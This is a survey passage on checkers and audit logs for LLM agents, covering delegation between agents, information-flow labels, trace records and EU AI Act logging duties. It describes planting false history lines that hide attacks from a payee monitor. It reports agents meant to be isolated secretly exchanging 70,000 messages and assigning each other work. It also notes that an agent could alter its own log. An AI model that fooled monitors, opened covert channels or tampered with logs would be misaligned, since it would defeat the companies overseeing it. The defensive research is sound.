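Agents that receive only a refusal often get stuck. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) reports this for several earlier checkers. In one task, the user wanted a business-class flight that the travel manual did not allow, so the agent should have booked economy. A rule-based checker blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but 5 runs ended without any flight. In another task, a checker that relied on a language model's judgment blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly treated the manual as requiring the user to confirm each one.

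When MENTOR, the paper's own checker, refuses a call, it names one that is permitted. Its rules come from a written manual, which language models translate into temporal logic and conditions on the inputs of calls. In the paper's example, the agent must check a trip's distance before booking it, and may not book a flight for a trip under 500 kilometres. The check must be for the same route, so looking up Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

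The software uses these rules to build a graph of the situations a run can reach. It treats the run as a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment determines the results. For each situation, it works out which calls would make compliance impossible and which would bring the task closer to completion. If the agent tries to book a train too early, MENTOR blocks the booking, quotes the rule and suggests the distance check. It also prevents the agent from finishing while the booking is outstanding. It can't force the agent to book, though, and in the main tests it stopped blocking the finish after 25 calls.

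Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted how many tasks the agent completed correctly in all five runs. This measure combines compliance and task success. The table shows results for two commercial models on three groups of tasks from MANTRA, a benchmark by some of the same researchers.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
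| IT operations (47) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Retail (57) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline (44) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

On a fourth group, both models gained 14 points. With so few tasks, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Haiku's airline results also show that advice can make an agent more consistent without raising its success rate in a single run, which was 67 percent both with and without MENTOR.

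Some weaker models didn't follow the advice. For example, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, sometimes kept repeating blocked calls. For open models like this one, MENTOR can also change the next-token probabilities so that the model can't name a forbidden tool and is more likely to name a useful one. The model can still combine inputs that are acceptable separately but forbidden together, so MENTOR also checks the finished call.

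MENTOR's decisions depend on language models to translate the manual into rules and to label free text, such as a tool's description of a distance, as facts that the rules can use. When Claude Opus 5 wrote the rules for the IT tasks, Llama succeeded in all three runs on 38 percent of the tasks, compared with 9 percent when a smaller Claude model wrote them. On one group of tasks, replacing the commercial labelling model with an open one reduced success from about 70 or 80 percent to less than 10 percent, although a small open model trained for the job did nearly as well as the commercial ones. MENTOR also checks only tool calls and isn't suited to tasks in which the agent has to talk with a person, so its tests don't cover approvals that a manager gives in conversation.

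## What changes when a step hands work to another agent?

The checks described so far follow a single agent. If the agent preparing the quarterly report starts a second agent to write the draft, the second agent's steps form a sub-path inside the first agent's delegation step:

s4 = (delegation, "Draft the report", the finished draft), with the sub-path P′ = (s′1, s′2, ..., s′m)

A checker that stores only the triple has the request and the reply but none of the steps in P′. Suppose the first agent has read only the customer database, while the second reads the unreleased revenue and writes "about 4.2 million euros" in the draft. The first agent's path contains no finance read, so when that agent proposes to email the draft to an outsider, the sample policy on data export scores the email 0.25 when it should score 0.75. A limit of 50 steps per run would also achieve little, since the agent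 could start ten others with 50 steps each.

Standard monitoring formats don't solve this. When one agent calls another, OpenTelemetry's conventions require the name of the operation and the provider, and the second agent's name, version and conversation number where available. They also recommend recording how many tokens the call used, which may show that the second agent read a lot but not what it read. None of the required or recommended fields holds a sensitivity label.

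### An information barrier between two agents

Kaptein and colleagues describe a financial firm that separates its traders from its advisers, who know about pending deals, much as in the Chinese Wall model. An advisory agent reads data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The table illustrates this with an invented takeover of a company called Norvik.

| Step | Agent | What happens | Entry in the shared state |
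|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Advisory | The model requests the deal file | None |
| a2 | Advisory | The archive returns the plan to take over Norvik | The advisory run holds deal data |
| a3 | Advisory | The model writes a question: how many Norvik shares could a buyer get this week? | None |
| a4, start | Advisory | The harness starts the trading agent with this question | The advisory run started the trading run |
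| t1 | Trading | The model requests the trading book | None |
| t2 | Trading | The trading system returns clients' open orders for Norvik shares | The trading run holds trading data |
| t3 | Trading | The model writes a reply, which mentions a client who is about to sell | None |
| a4, end | Advisory | The reply enters the advisory agent's context | The advisory run holds deal data and trading data |

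Each agent opens only files it is allowed to open. The advisory path contains a read of a deal file, a question and an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer came from clients' orders. In the trading path, a question about a share is followed by a read of the trading book and an answer, and nothing records that the question came from a run that held data about a takeover. Once the shared state records that the advisory run holds deal data and has started the trading run, the checker can refuse t2 before the trading agent opens the trading book.

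Kaptein and colleagues focus on the reply, which gives the advisory agent information from both sides of the barrier. The question may do more harm, because it reveals to the trading agent that the advisers are interested in Norvik. If that agent later buys Norvik shares, the firm may be trading on inside information. Stopping the delegation itself at a4 would therefore be safer.

They also call this policy the clearest illustration of why shared state is necessary, because no agent's own path is enough to apply it. That claim is too strong for this example. The request at a4 names the trading agent, so a checker with a list of which agents work on which side could refuse it from the advisory path alone. The shared state becomes necessary when the checker can't decide from the name. For instance, the advisory agent might ask a general research agent that works for both sides, and the research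 agent might then open the trading book.

### What has to pass between the two paths

Kaptein and colleagues recommend that a sub-path pass back at least the highest sensitivity level it reached and any barrier labels it picked up. In the quarterly report example, the draft would then arrive with the finance label, so the checker would hold the email.

Labels also have to travel in the other direction. Otherwise, an agent that had read the unreleased figures could pass them to a new agent with no labels, which could then email them. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, present a checker that prevents this by starting each sub-agent with the label of the agent that created it. Their label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may read the material and t is how far the system trusts it. When two pieces of material meet, the new label is

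(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Suppose the first agent holds trusted material that the manager, the auditor and the sales team may read. The second agent reads finance figures meant only for the manager and the auditor, and then an untrusted web page. Its reply is therefore untrusted, and only the manager and the auditor may read it. If the first agent reads the reply, it can no longer email the sales team or take any step that requires trusted material.

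Other facts about a sub-path need different treatment.

| Fact | How to combine the two paths |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Keep the higher level |
| Barrier labels | Keep all labels from both |
| Steps, emails sent, money spent | Add them up |
| Approvals | Do not carry them over |

In APPA, a pending approval never passes between an agent and its sub-agent, so the manager's permission for one email can't be used for another. All the agents in a task share a log of completed actions. If the first agent discards a sub-agent's work, any email the sub-agent sent still counts, because discarding the work doesn't unsend the email.

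### When labels only accumulate

Under these rules, a label can spread but never disappear. Suppose the first agent asks a second one whether the accountants have closed the quarter. The second agent opens the finance system and replies "yes", and its reply carries the finance label to the first agent. From then on, the checker holds even the first agent's email to a caterer, just as it held the lunch invitation earlier. This problem is usually called *label creep*.

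In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used a simulation without a language model to measure how far a company can reduce label creep by arranging its agents differently. Each task was a random set of tool calls, usually 20, and some calls needed the results of others. Calls marked as sensitive gave the agent a "high" label, which it kept and passed on with its results. The researchers measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it.

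Delegation is most commonly arranged with one coordinator that passes results between specialists. With five specialists and four sensitive calls per task, about 5 percentage points more of those calls were affected under this arrangement than in an ideal layout, where agents send results directly to those that need them. The coordinator picks up the label from one specialist and can pass it to the next. Across nine layouts, the loss tended to be smaller when there were more direct links (rank correlation of −0.96).

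Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each new context keeps some labels apart. But the company has to monitor every link between agents. Five agents that can all contact one another have 10 links, and 20 have 190. Assigning the sensitive tools to a few agents helped in every layout, which supports giving one agent the finance tools and having the others ask it for results. Even the ideal layout left some loss, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that a company also needs a safe way to remove labels. Their measure probably overstates the harm, since querying an internal database may still be acceptable under a high label.

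Restricting what a sub-agent can return can limit label creep. In APPA, the first agent can specify the form of the answer before the sub-agent reads anything, such as a yes or no, a number within a range, or an item from a fixed list. The reply can't include free text, so it can't contain a planted instruction. Kravchenko and colleagues point out that a hijacked sub-agent could still answer "yes" when the truth is "no", and that even one word can reveal a secret. Someone at the company has to decide in advance that the finance label can be removed from a yes or no about the closing of the quarter.

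The researchers tested this in 200 runs across 20 office scenarios. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88 percent of the runs with the full system and 56.5 percent when it could not start sub-agents. No attack succeeded in either case. The corresponding author's address is at Archestra, and the scenarios appear to be the researchers' own, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other work. The result still suggests that doing the risky reading in a separate context can recover much of the task completion lost to strict labels.

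The first agent can also pass material on without reading it. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an outer agent sends a message without seeing the untrusted data that its sub-agent handled. The sub-agent keeps its tools, but the labels restrict what it may do after it reads untrusted data. The paper's test on 105 AgentDojo attacks can't show how well this works, because every model resisted all the attacks even without the policies.

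A third approach is to estimate which inputs affected a reply. The usual practice is to give a reply the labels of everything the model received, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes as sound but possibly too conservative. *Sightline* (2026) keeps only the labels of inputs whose content seems to flow into the next tool call. With a small model, Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real flow in 3.9 percent of episodes. A policy using the remaining labels blocked all 34 attack calls. A company might accept that error rate for an order to a caterer, but it would be hard to defend for the information barrier around a takeover.

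### When two agents act at the same moment

A firm with many agents may run several copies of its checker, each with its own copy of the shared state. With *eventual consistency*, an entry made in one copy reaches the others after a short delay. In the Norvik example, this delay would rarely matter, because the advisory model needs time to write its question after reading the deal file. The delay matters more when agents work in parallel.

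Suppose a research agent starts two sub-agents at once. One asks to open the deal file while the other asks to open the trading book. Each checker finds no barrier label in its copy of the execution path and allows the read. Both labels arrive a moment later, too late to stop either read. A checker can still keep the second reply out of the research agent's context if it compares the labels before delivering that reply.

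*Strict consistency* would prevent the two reads from both going ahead. As with agents that share a budget, the checker has to decide on a request and record the decision in a single operation, so it allows whichever request comes first and refuses the other. But every protected read then has to wait for a central record, which may be in another data centre, and for any requests ahead of it. If the record is unreachable, the agents have to stop.

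Kaptein and colleagues think eventual consistency is enough for most policies, but that the most sensitive barriers may need strict consistency. They acknowledge that Kyvvu's own product uses eventual consistency and could miss violations when many agents act at once. Since the shared state holds only labels and counts, the overhead of strict checks should be manageable if the firm limits them to data behind a barrier.

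Their design has another timing problem. It updates the shared state when a step completes, but a delegation completes only when the sub-agent has replied. Taken literally, this means the link between the advisory run and the trading run would appear after t2, by which time the trading book was already open. The checker should therefore record the link when it allows the delegation, and record a label when it allows the read.

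### Passing authority down a chain

A sub-agent can also delegate work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how information gets lost during delegation. A coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives a sub-agent part of it. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. Agents also often pass on all their permissions, even though an agent that only has to summarise a document should not inherit the right to change it.

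The paper finds that recent proposals agree on the main remedies: keeping a record of the whole chain, narrowing the permissions at each link, and tying those permissions to one task. It notes that this agreement comes from a few early sources. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds limits a company could set on a delegation, such as a maximum number of links, a condition like "only for data in the EU", or approval by several people.

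Withdrawing permission is harder when several agents share a sub-agent. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission remains. If the sales manager withdraws permission from the drafting agent, that agent can keep working for the finance manager.

In practice, the chain of delegation often can't be proved. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act on a user's behalf, handles a single delegation well. But the paper found no protocol that could prove which person had authorised which action by an agent three or four links down. Narrowing permissions at each link and having both sides sign the delegation were still only proposals.

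### Whose violation is it?

Suppose the drafting agent emails the unreleased figures to a stranger, and that step gets a violation score of 0.785. Kaptein and colleagues leave open whether the score should also count against the agent that delegated the work. If it counts against both agents, the company's risk budget records 1.57 for a single leak. If it counts against only the drafting agent, an agent that delegates all its risky work will have a clean record. A company could count the leak once in the budget, at the step where it happened, and show it in both agents' records.

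That settles the arithmetic but not who is responsible. In the Norvik example, neither agent opened a file that was off limits to it. The fault more plausibly lies with whoever allowed the advisory agent to call the trading agent, or whoever left the barrier out of the checker's policies. Agents can't be held responsible in any useful sense, so the record has to make it possible to identify a person who can.

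*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that a user can't be expected to audit an agent many links away. It proposes "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the user for new authority. Presumably the company behind the agent would accept the liability, under a contract. Stopping to ask is easier to implement, but frequent requests would bring back the problem of users who approve without reading.

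### Agents from different organisations

A personal agent may soon arrange a trip by contacting the agents of hotels and train companies, an example from *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The user then relies on several companies that have no common checker and no shared state, and a hotel has good reason not to show its agent's execution path to outsiders. Kaptein and colleagues restrict their framework to one organisation and leave questions of trust, liability and information sharing to later work.

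A company can still control its own side of the exchange. A request to another company's agent sends data out, so the checker should apply the same policies to it as to an email. It should also treat the reply as untrusted, like a web page. Any label the other company attaches is only as reliable as that company.

After an incident, the company that delegated the work and the company that received it may disagree about who asked for what. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose evidence of which company released a given output and whether the delegating company approved the delegation. The software that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, signs a fingerprint of each output, and both companies sign a record of the delegation.

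The second signature matters if someone steals the sub-agent's key. If only the sub-agent's company signed, the thief could claim that any other company had delegated the work. With two signatures, the thief would need both keys. In a test of 30 tasks with a real language model, the method accepted every valid delegation and added about 42 milliseconds to an average of 771. The three services in that test ran on one computer, so the delay between real companies would probably be longer. The delegating company also has to be online to sign, or the delegation fails. Liu and Yu stress that a signature shows who released an output, not whether it was safe. The signatures would not have revealed what the trading agent had read.

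### Links that no delegation records

One run can influence another without any delegation, as when unreleased revenue reached the newsletter through a note saved during the quarterly report. The same can happen through shared folders and messages between agents. If the advisory agent saves a note about Norvik in a shared folder and the trading agent later opens it, the shared state contains no link between the two runs, so a checker that looks only for delegations will allow the read.

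The label therefore has to stay with the note. *SafeFlow* (2026) copies labels onto messages between agents and onto material retrieved from storage. It blocks an action if protected data would reach an outside recipient, and a model's explanation can't remove a label. This works only for channels the checker can observe.

Agents may also find channels nobody intended them to have. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned each other work. Someone who examined only the official delegation steps could have concluded that the agents' runs were separate.

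Two runs can influence each other even if neither delegated to the other. To judge whether they were independent, a company has to consider every place that one run can write to and the other can read from, including services meant for other purposes. If the runs don't need to share such a place, giving each its own copy is safer than trying to label everything that passes through it.

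## What must the record of a run contain, and can it be trusted?

A check on earlier steps can only be as good as the record of those steps. If the harness fails to record the finance read at s4, the checker treats the email with the unreleased figures as harmless. If the record contains an approval that no manager gave, the email goes out. An auditor also needs the record after the run to find out why the checker held one email and released another.

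### What an auditor needs

Kaptein and colleagues want any auditor to be able to recompute the checker's decisions, so the company has to store everything the policies used at the time, along with the score and the result. The table shows such an entry for the quarterly report email, with the same sensitivity levels and thresholds as before.

| Item | Entry for the email |
|---|---|
| Agent version | The agent's owner, purpose and risk class, and a fingerprint of its definition |
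| Partial path or state summary | Steps s1 to s7, or "highest sensitivity 3, seven steps, no approval" |
| Shared state | No barrier labels, no links to other runs |
| Proposed step | An email, with its recipient, subject line and attachment |
| Policy version | Sensitivity ceiling 4, at most 50 steps, approval required from 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Score | 0.75 for data export, 0.14 for length, 0.785 combined |
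| Action taken | Held for the manager's approval |

The auditor can recompute the combined score from this entry and confirm that the checker was right to ask the manager. Suppose the company later raises the sensitivity ceiling from 4 to 10. The same email would then score 0.3 for data export and about 0.40 overall, which is low enough to pass. An auditor who had only the current policy would wrongly conclude that the checker had made a mistake. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend recording the policy version at every step.

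The fingerprint, or *hash*, is a short code that software computes from the agent's definition, including its instructions and tools. Any change to the definition produces a different hash. An auditor can use the hash to identify the definition that was running, but only if the company has kept its old definitions.

Kaptein and colleagues' list omits the time of the decision. Under their policy on permitted hours, an auditor who recomputes a midnight decision at noon will get a different result unless the record includes the time. Some policies also require looking up facts outside the path, such as how a customer paid. The record has to include the result of the lookup, because the database may have changed since.

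An auditor can recompute the score from a state summary, but can't tell from it whether the summary was right. If someone had mistakenly given the finance system a sensitivity of 1, the email would have scored 0.25 for data export, and the auditor would have calculated the same score. The auditor would need the path to see that the agent had read unreleased profits.

### What existing records leave out

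Kekatos and colleagues examined how much of the information that history-dependent policies need appears in the three collections of recorded runs they used. The table gives the share of runs or records that contain each kind of information.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
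| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Clock times | None | None | None |
| State before and after a step | None | None | None |
| Whether an action is reversible | None | None | None |

Researchers built these collections to study attacks and unsafe behaviour, and a company's own logs may well contain more. But because of the gaps, nobody can use the collections as they stand to test, for example, a rule about expired approvals.

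The first count looked only at the names of tools, so it could have missed approvals given in another form. Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages in STAC for words that grant permission. A strict search found them in 39 of the 483 runs, compared with 6 in the first count. The permission came before the harmful step, when it could have affected a checker's decision, in only 3 runs.

They then examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, the simulated customer service tasks in which the agent must get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. Users wrote about seven messages per run on average, compared with one in AgentDojo. In 52.5 percent of the runs, a user explicitly gave permission before the agent made a change. None of τ-bench's 26 tools records approvals, so a checker that looked only at tool calls would have missed these approvals. A company therefore needs a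 point in the run where a person can answer the agent, and a harness that records a reply such as "yes, go ahead" as an approval in the path.

### Twelve fields for each event

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for each event. They give only the names of most fields, so the table shows one way to fill them in for a report that goes to the company's auditor after the manager's approval.

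| Field | Entry for the email | A rule that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| timestamp | 14 October, 16:05 | Approvals expire after 24 hours |
| actor | The report agent | Only the report agent may send reports |
| tool | The company's email tool | Agents may use only listed tools |
| action | Send outside the company | Outside messages need approval |
| object | The draft report | An approval covers one document |
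| recipient | The auditor's address | Unknown recipients need approval |
| source | The customer database | No recipient may come from a web page |
| approval_id | The number of the manager's approval | Each approval allows one email |
| session_id | The number of this run | A new contact must predate the run |
| state_before | Report not yet sent | The agent may send a report only once |
| state_after | Report sent | The agent may not finish with the report unsent |
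| trust_domain | The company's own systems | Untrusted data may not determine a recipient |

The collections contain the tool and the action, and some of the objects and recipients. They have no clock times, approval numbers, session numbers, states or trust domains.

According to Kekatos and colleagues, recording the fields takes little extra work because the harness has all twelve when it calls a tool. That is plausible for the time and the recipient, but less so for the source, because the model writes the address into the request and the harness may have to infer which earlier output the address came from. Recording the states may also require an extra query to another system.

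The twelve fields describe what the agent did, so a company also needs to record the policy version, the score and the checker's decision. None of the fields explicitly links a sub-agent's run to the run that started it, and the information barrier between the advisory and trading agents depends on that link.

### False history

A complete record can still mislead the checker. For example, the rule about known payees accepts a payment if the account number appeared earlier as a sender or recipient. An attacker who can insert text that the agent reads may be able to make their own account number appear in one of those roles.

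Kekatos and colleagues tested this on the attacks that the payee and email-recipient rules had flagged. They added one line to the record of each run, naming the attacker's account or address as if it were already on file. They measured only whether this line stopped the monitor from flagging the attack. When the line was formatted like an entry in an account or contact list, the payee rule stopped flagging 94 percent of 403 banking runs, and the recipient rule stopped flagging 99 percent of 203 office runs. Mentioning the attacker in an ordinary sentence had no effect, because the monitor recognises contacts by their format.

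The revised rules count a payee or recipient as known only if it appears in the response to a lookup that the agent actually made. The planted line answered no lookup, so the revised rules again flagged every run containing it. They flagged as many attacks and harmless runs as before. Trusting only tool results would not have been enough, because the recipient rule already did this and the planted line took the form of a tool result.

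This result covers only the kind of planted line the researchers tried. They note that an attacker could still succeed by forging a lookup or taking over the tool that answers it. For payments, there may be an easier way, because the rule accepts earlier senders as payees, and anyone who sends the company one euro becomes a real sender in its account data. The company could close this gap by accepting only accounts it has already paid.

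Kekatos and colleagues also compared what a monitor can do when given increasingly detailed records of the banking runs. Each row of the table adds information to the record in the row above.

| Information in the record | Rule it allows | Harmless runs flagged | Flagged attacks that a planted line hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | No payment without approval | 11 of 25 | Not applicable |
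| Payee | No payment to an unknown payee | 6 of 25 | 94% |
| The lookup that returned the payee | The same, with known payees confirmed by a lookup | 6 of 25 | 0% |
| Approvals | No payment without approval for that payee | Untestable | Untestable |
| Clock times and states | Approvals that expire | Untestable | Untestable |

The second and third rows differ only when someone plants false history, so a company that tested both versions of the rule on ordinary runs would see no reason to prefer the safer one. The last two rows can't be tested because none of the 1,545 banking runs contains an approval or a clock time.

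### Who writes the record

In their survey of records of agents' actions, Wang and colleagues sort the links between steps into three kinds by origin. The harness writes *instrumented* links as it executes the steps. A person or a model adds *inferred* links afterwards. *Declared* links are the agent's own claims, which they consider the weakest evidence.

The same distinction applies to approvals. If a manager clicks "approve" and the harness records the click, the approval is instrumented. If the agent writes that the manager has approved, the approval is only declared, even when the harness stores the sentence faithfully. The customers' consent in the test of Agent-C was also only declared, because the agent itself reported it through a tool.

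Whether the log can be trusted also depends on who can change it later. If the agent's file tool can reach the folder where the log is stored, the agent could delete the entry for the finance read or add an approval, by mistake or because of a planted instruction. The harness should write the log to a place that none of the agent's tools can reach. This is harder to guarantee for an agent that runs its own code.

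The people who run a log can change it even if the agent can't, which matters when a customer or regulator has to rely on the company's own records. Wang and colleagues distinguish ordinary logs from *tamper-evident* and *attested* ones. In a tamper-evident log, each entry can include a hash of the previous entry, so an entry that is later changed no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the later hashes, so the company should regularly give the latest hash to an outsider. Attestation adds evidence of which software produced the log, such as a signature from protected hardware. The published descriptions of the monitoring systems in the survey don't mention either protection, though some of the systems may have it.

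These protections would not have stopped the attack with the false payees. Nobody changes the log in that attack, and it accurately records the text that reached the agent. The monitor wrongly treats that text as fact about the company's past payments.

### Order and influence

Even a detailed log records only the order of steps, not whether a competitor's page affected the email. Wang and colleagues advise companies that want to audit their agents to log whole steps. They recommend spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay steps and on a procedure for people to judge, by a fixed standard, whether the evidence supported what the agent claimed or did.

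An auditor who suspects that the page supplied the recipient's address could rerun s7 twenty times with the recorded context and twenty times with the page removed. If the address appears in fifteen of the first set and none of the second, the page very probably influenced the choice. One run with the page and one without would prove little because the model's output varies. The auditor also needs the exact context the model received, including any summary from compaction, and the provider must still offer the same model.

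Without a replay, the auditor can report that the agent read the page first and that the address appears on it, but not that the email would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Wang and colleagues apply the same limit to assigning blame among several agents. A log can show that a sub-agent sent a message, but the audit should present the claim that the message caused the harm as an inference.

### The trace contains the data it protects

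A full trace of the quarterly report run contains the unreleased figures at least three times. Even if the checker holds the email, an engineer with access to the logs can read the figures. If the company sends its traces to an outside monitoring service, the figures leave the company anyway.

Like OpenTelemetry, Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing the contents of steps separately, under stricter access and possibly for a shorter time. The company would always keep facts about the decisions, such as "finance read, sensitivity 3, outside email, held at 0.785", and make them widely available to auditors. It would open the contents only to investigate incidents.

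The facts about decisions are enough to recompute scores that depend on labels and counts, but not to check whether the draft contained the profit figure or whether a payee's account number matched an earlier one. Even the labels can reveal secrets. Anyone who read that an advisory run holds data on a takeover of Norvik would learn about the deal, so the company should replace such names with codes.

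### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, and Annex I lists laws on products that may contain high-risk AI. These duties would probably apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but not to one that only prepares a quarterly report. This legal category is separate from any risk class that a company gives its own agents. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, who uses it.

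The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

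Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months may be too short for an agent that ranks applicants, since a rejected applicant could complain after that. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, so they may not cover the steps of a sub-agent that another firm runs.

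Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, confirms that EU rules on personal data apply to data processed under it. A company therefore can't use the Act's logging duty as a reason to store everything indefinitely.

As Kaptein and colleagues summarise Article 14, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use and intervene when necessary. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to believe it presents a risk as the Act defines it.

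Kaptein and colleagues argue that pausing a run for approval directly implements Article 14, but that sending every action to a reviewer would satisfy its wording and defeat its purpose. The record should include what the reviewer saw, so that an auditor can judge whether the oversight was effective. An entry such as "Approved by the manager" does not show whether the manager knew that the draft contained unreleased figures.

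The duties for high-risk systems no longer take effect in August 2026, the date given in their March 2026 paper, because the EU postponed them in July through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The pages on artificialintelligenceact.eu for *Article 12*, *Article 19* and *Article 26* now give 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. Article 14 belongs to the same group of requirements as Article 12, so the same dates presumably apply.

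The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to limit some duties for high-risk systems connected to products, if the product laws already protect people at least as well. The Commission can limit Articles 12, 14 and 19, among others, but not Article 26. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties are affected.

### What the Act leaves open about individual steps

Articles 12, 19 and 26 refer to "events" and "logs" without defining a step of an agent's run. They don't explicitly require a record of each tool call's input and output, the links between agents, the policy version or the checker's reason for allowing a step. They also don't prescribe a file format or a tamper-evident log.

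Kaptein and colleagues believe their record of steps and decisions directly addresses Article 12 of the EU AI Act, though two of them are affiliated with a company that sells such records. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* is stricter about high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors do not satisfy the article, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight.

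Article 12 does not settle the disagreement, since it requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". For an agent that ranks job applicants, a log of start times and error messages would be hard to defend as appropriate, because it would not show which documents the agent had read before it rejected someone.
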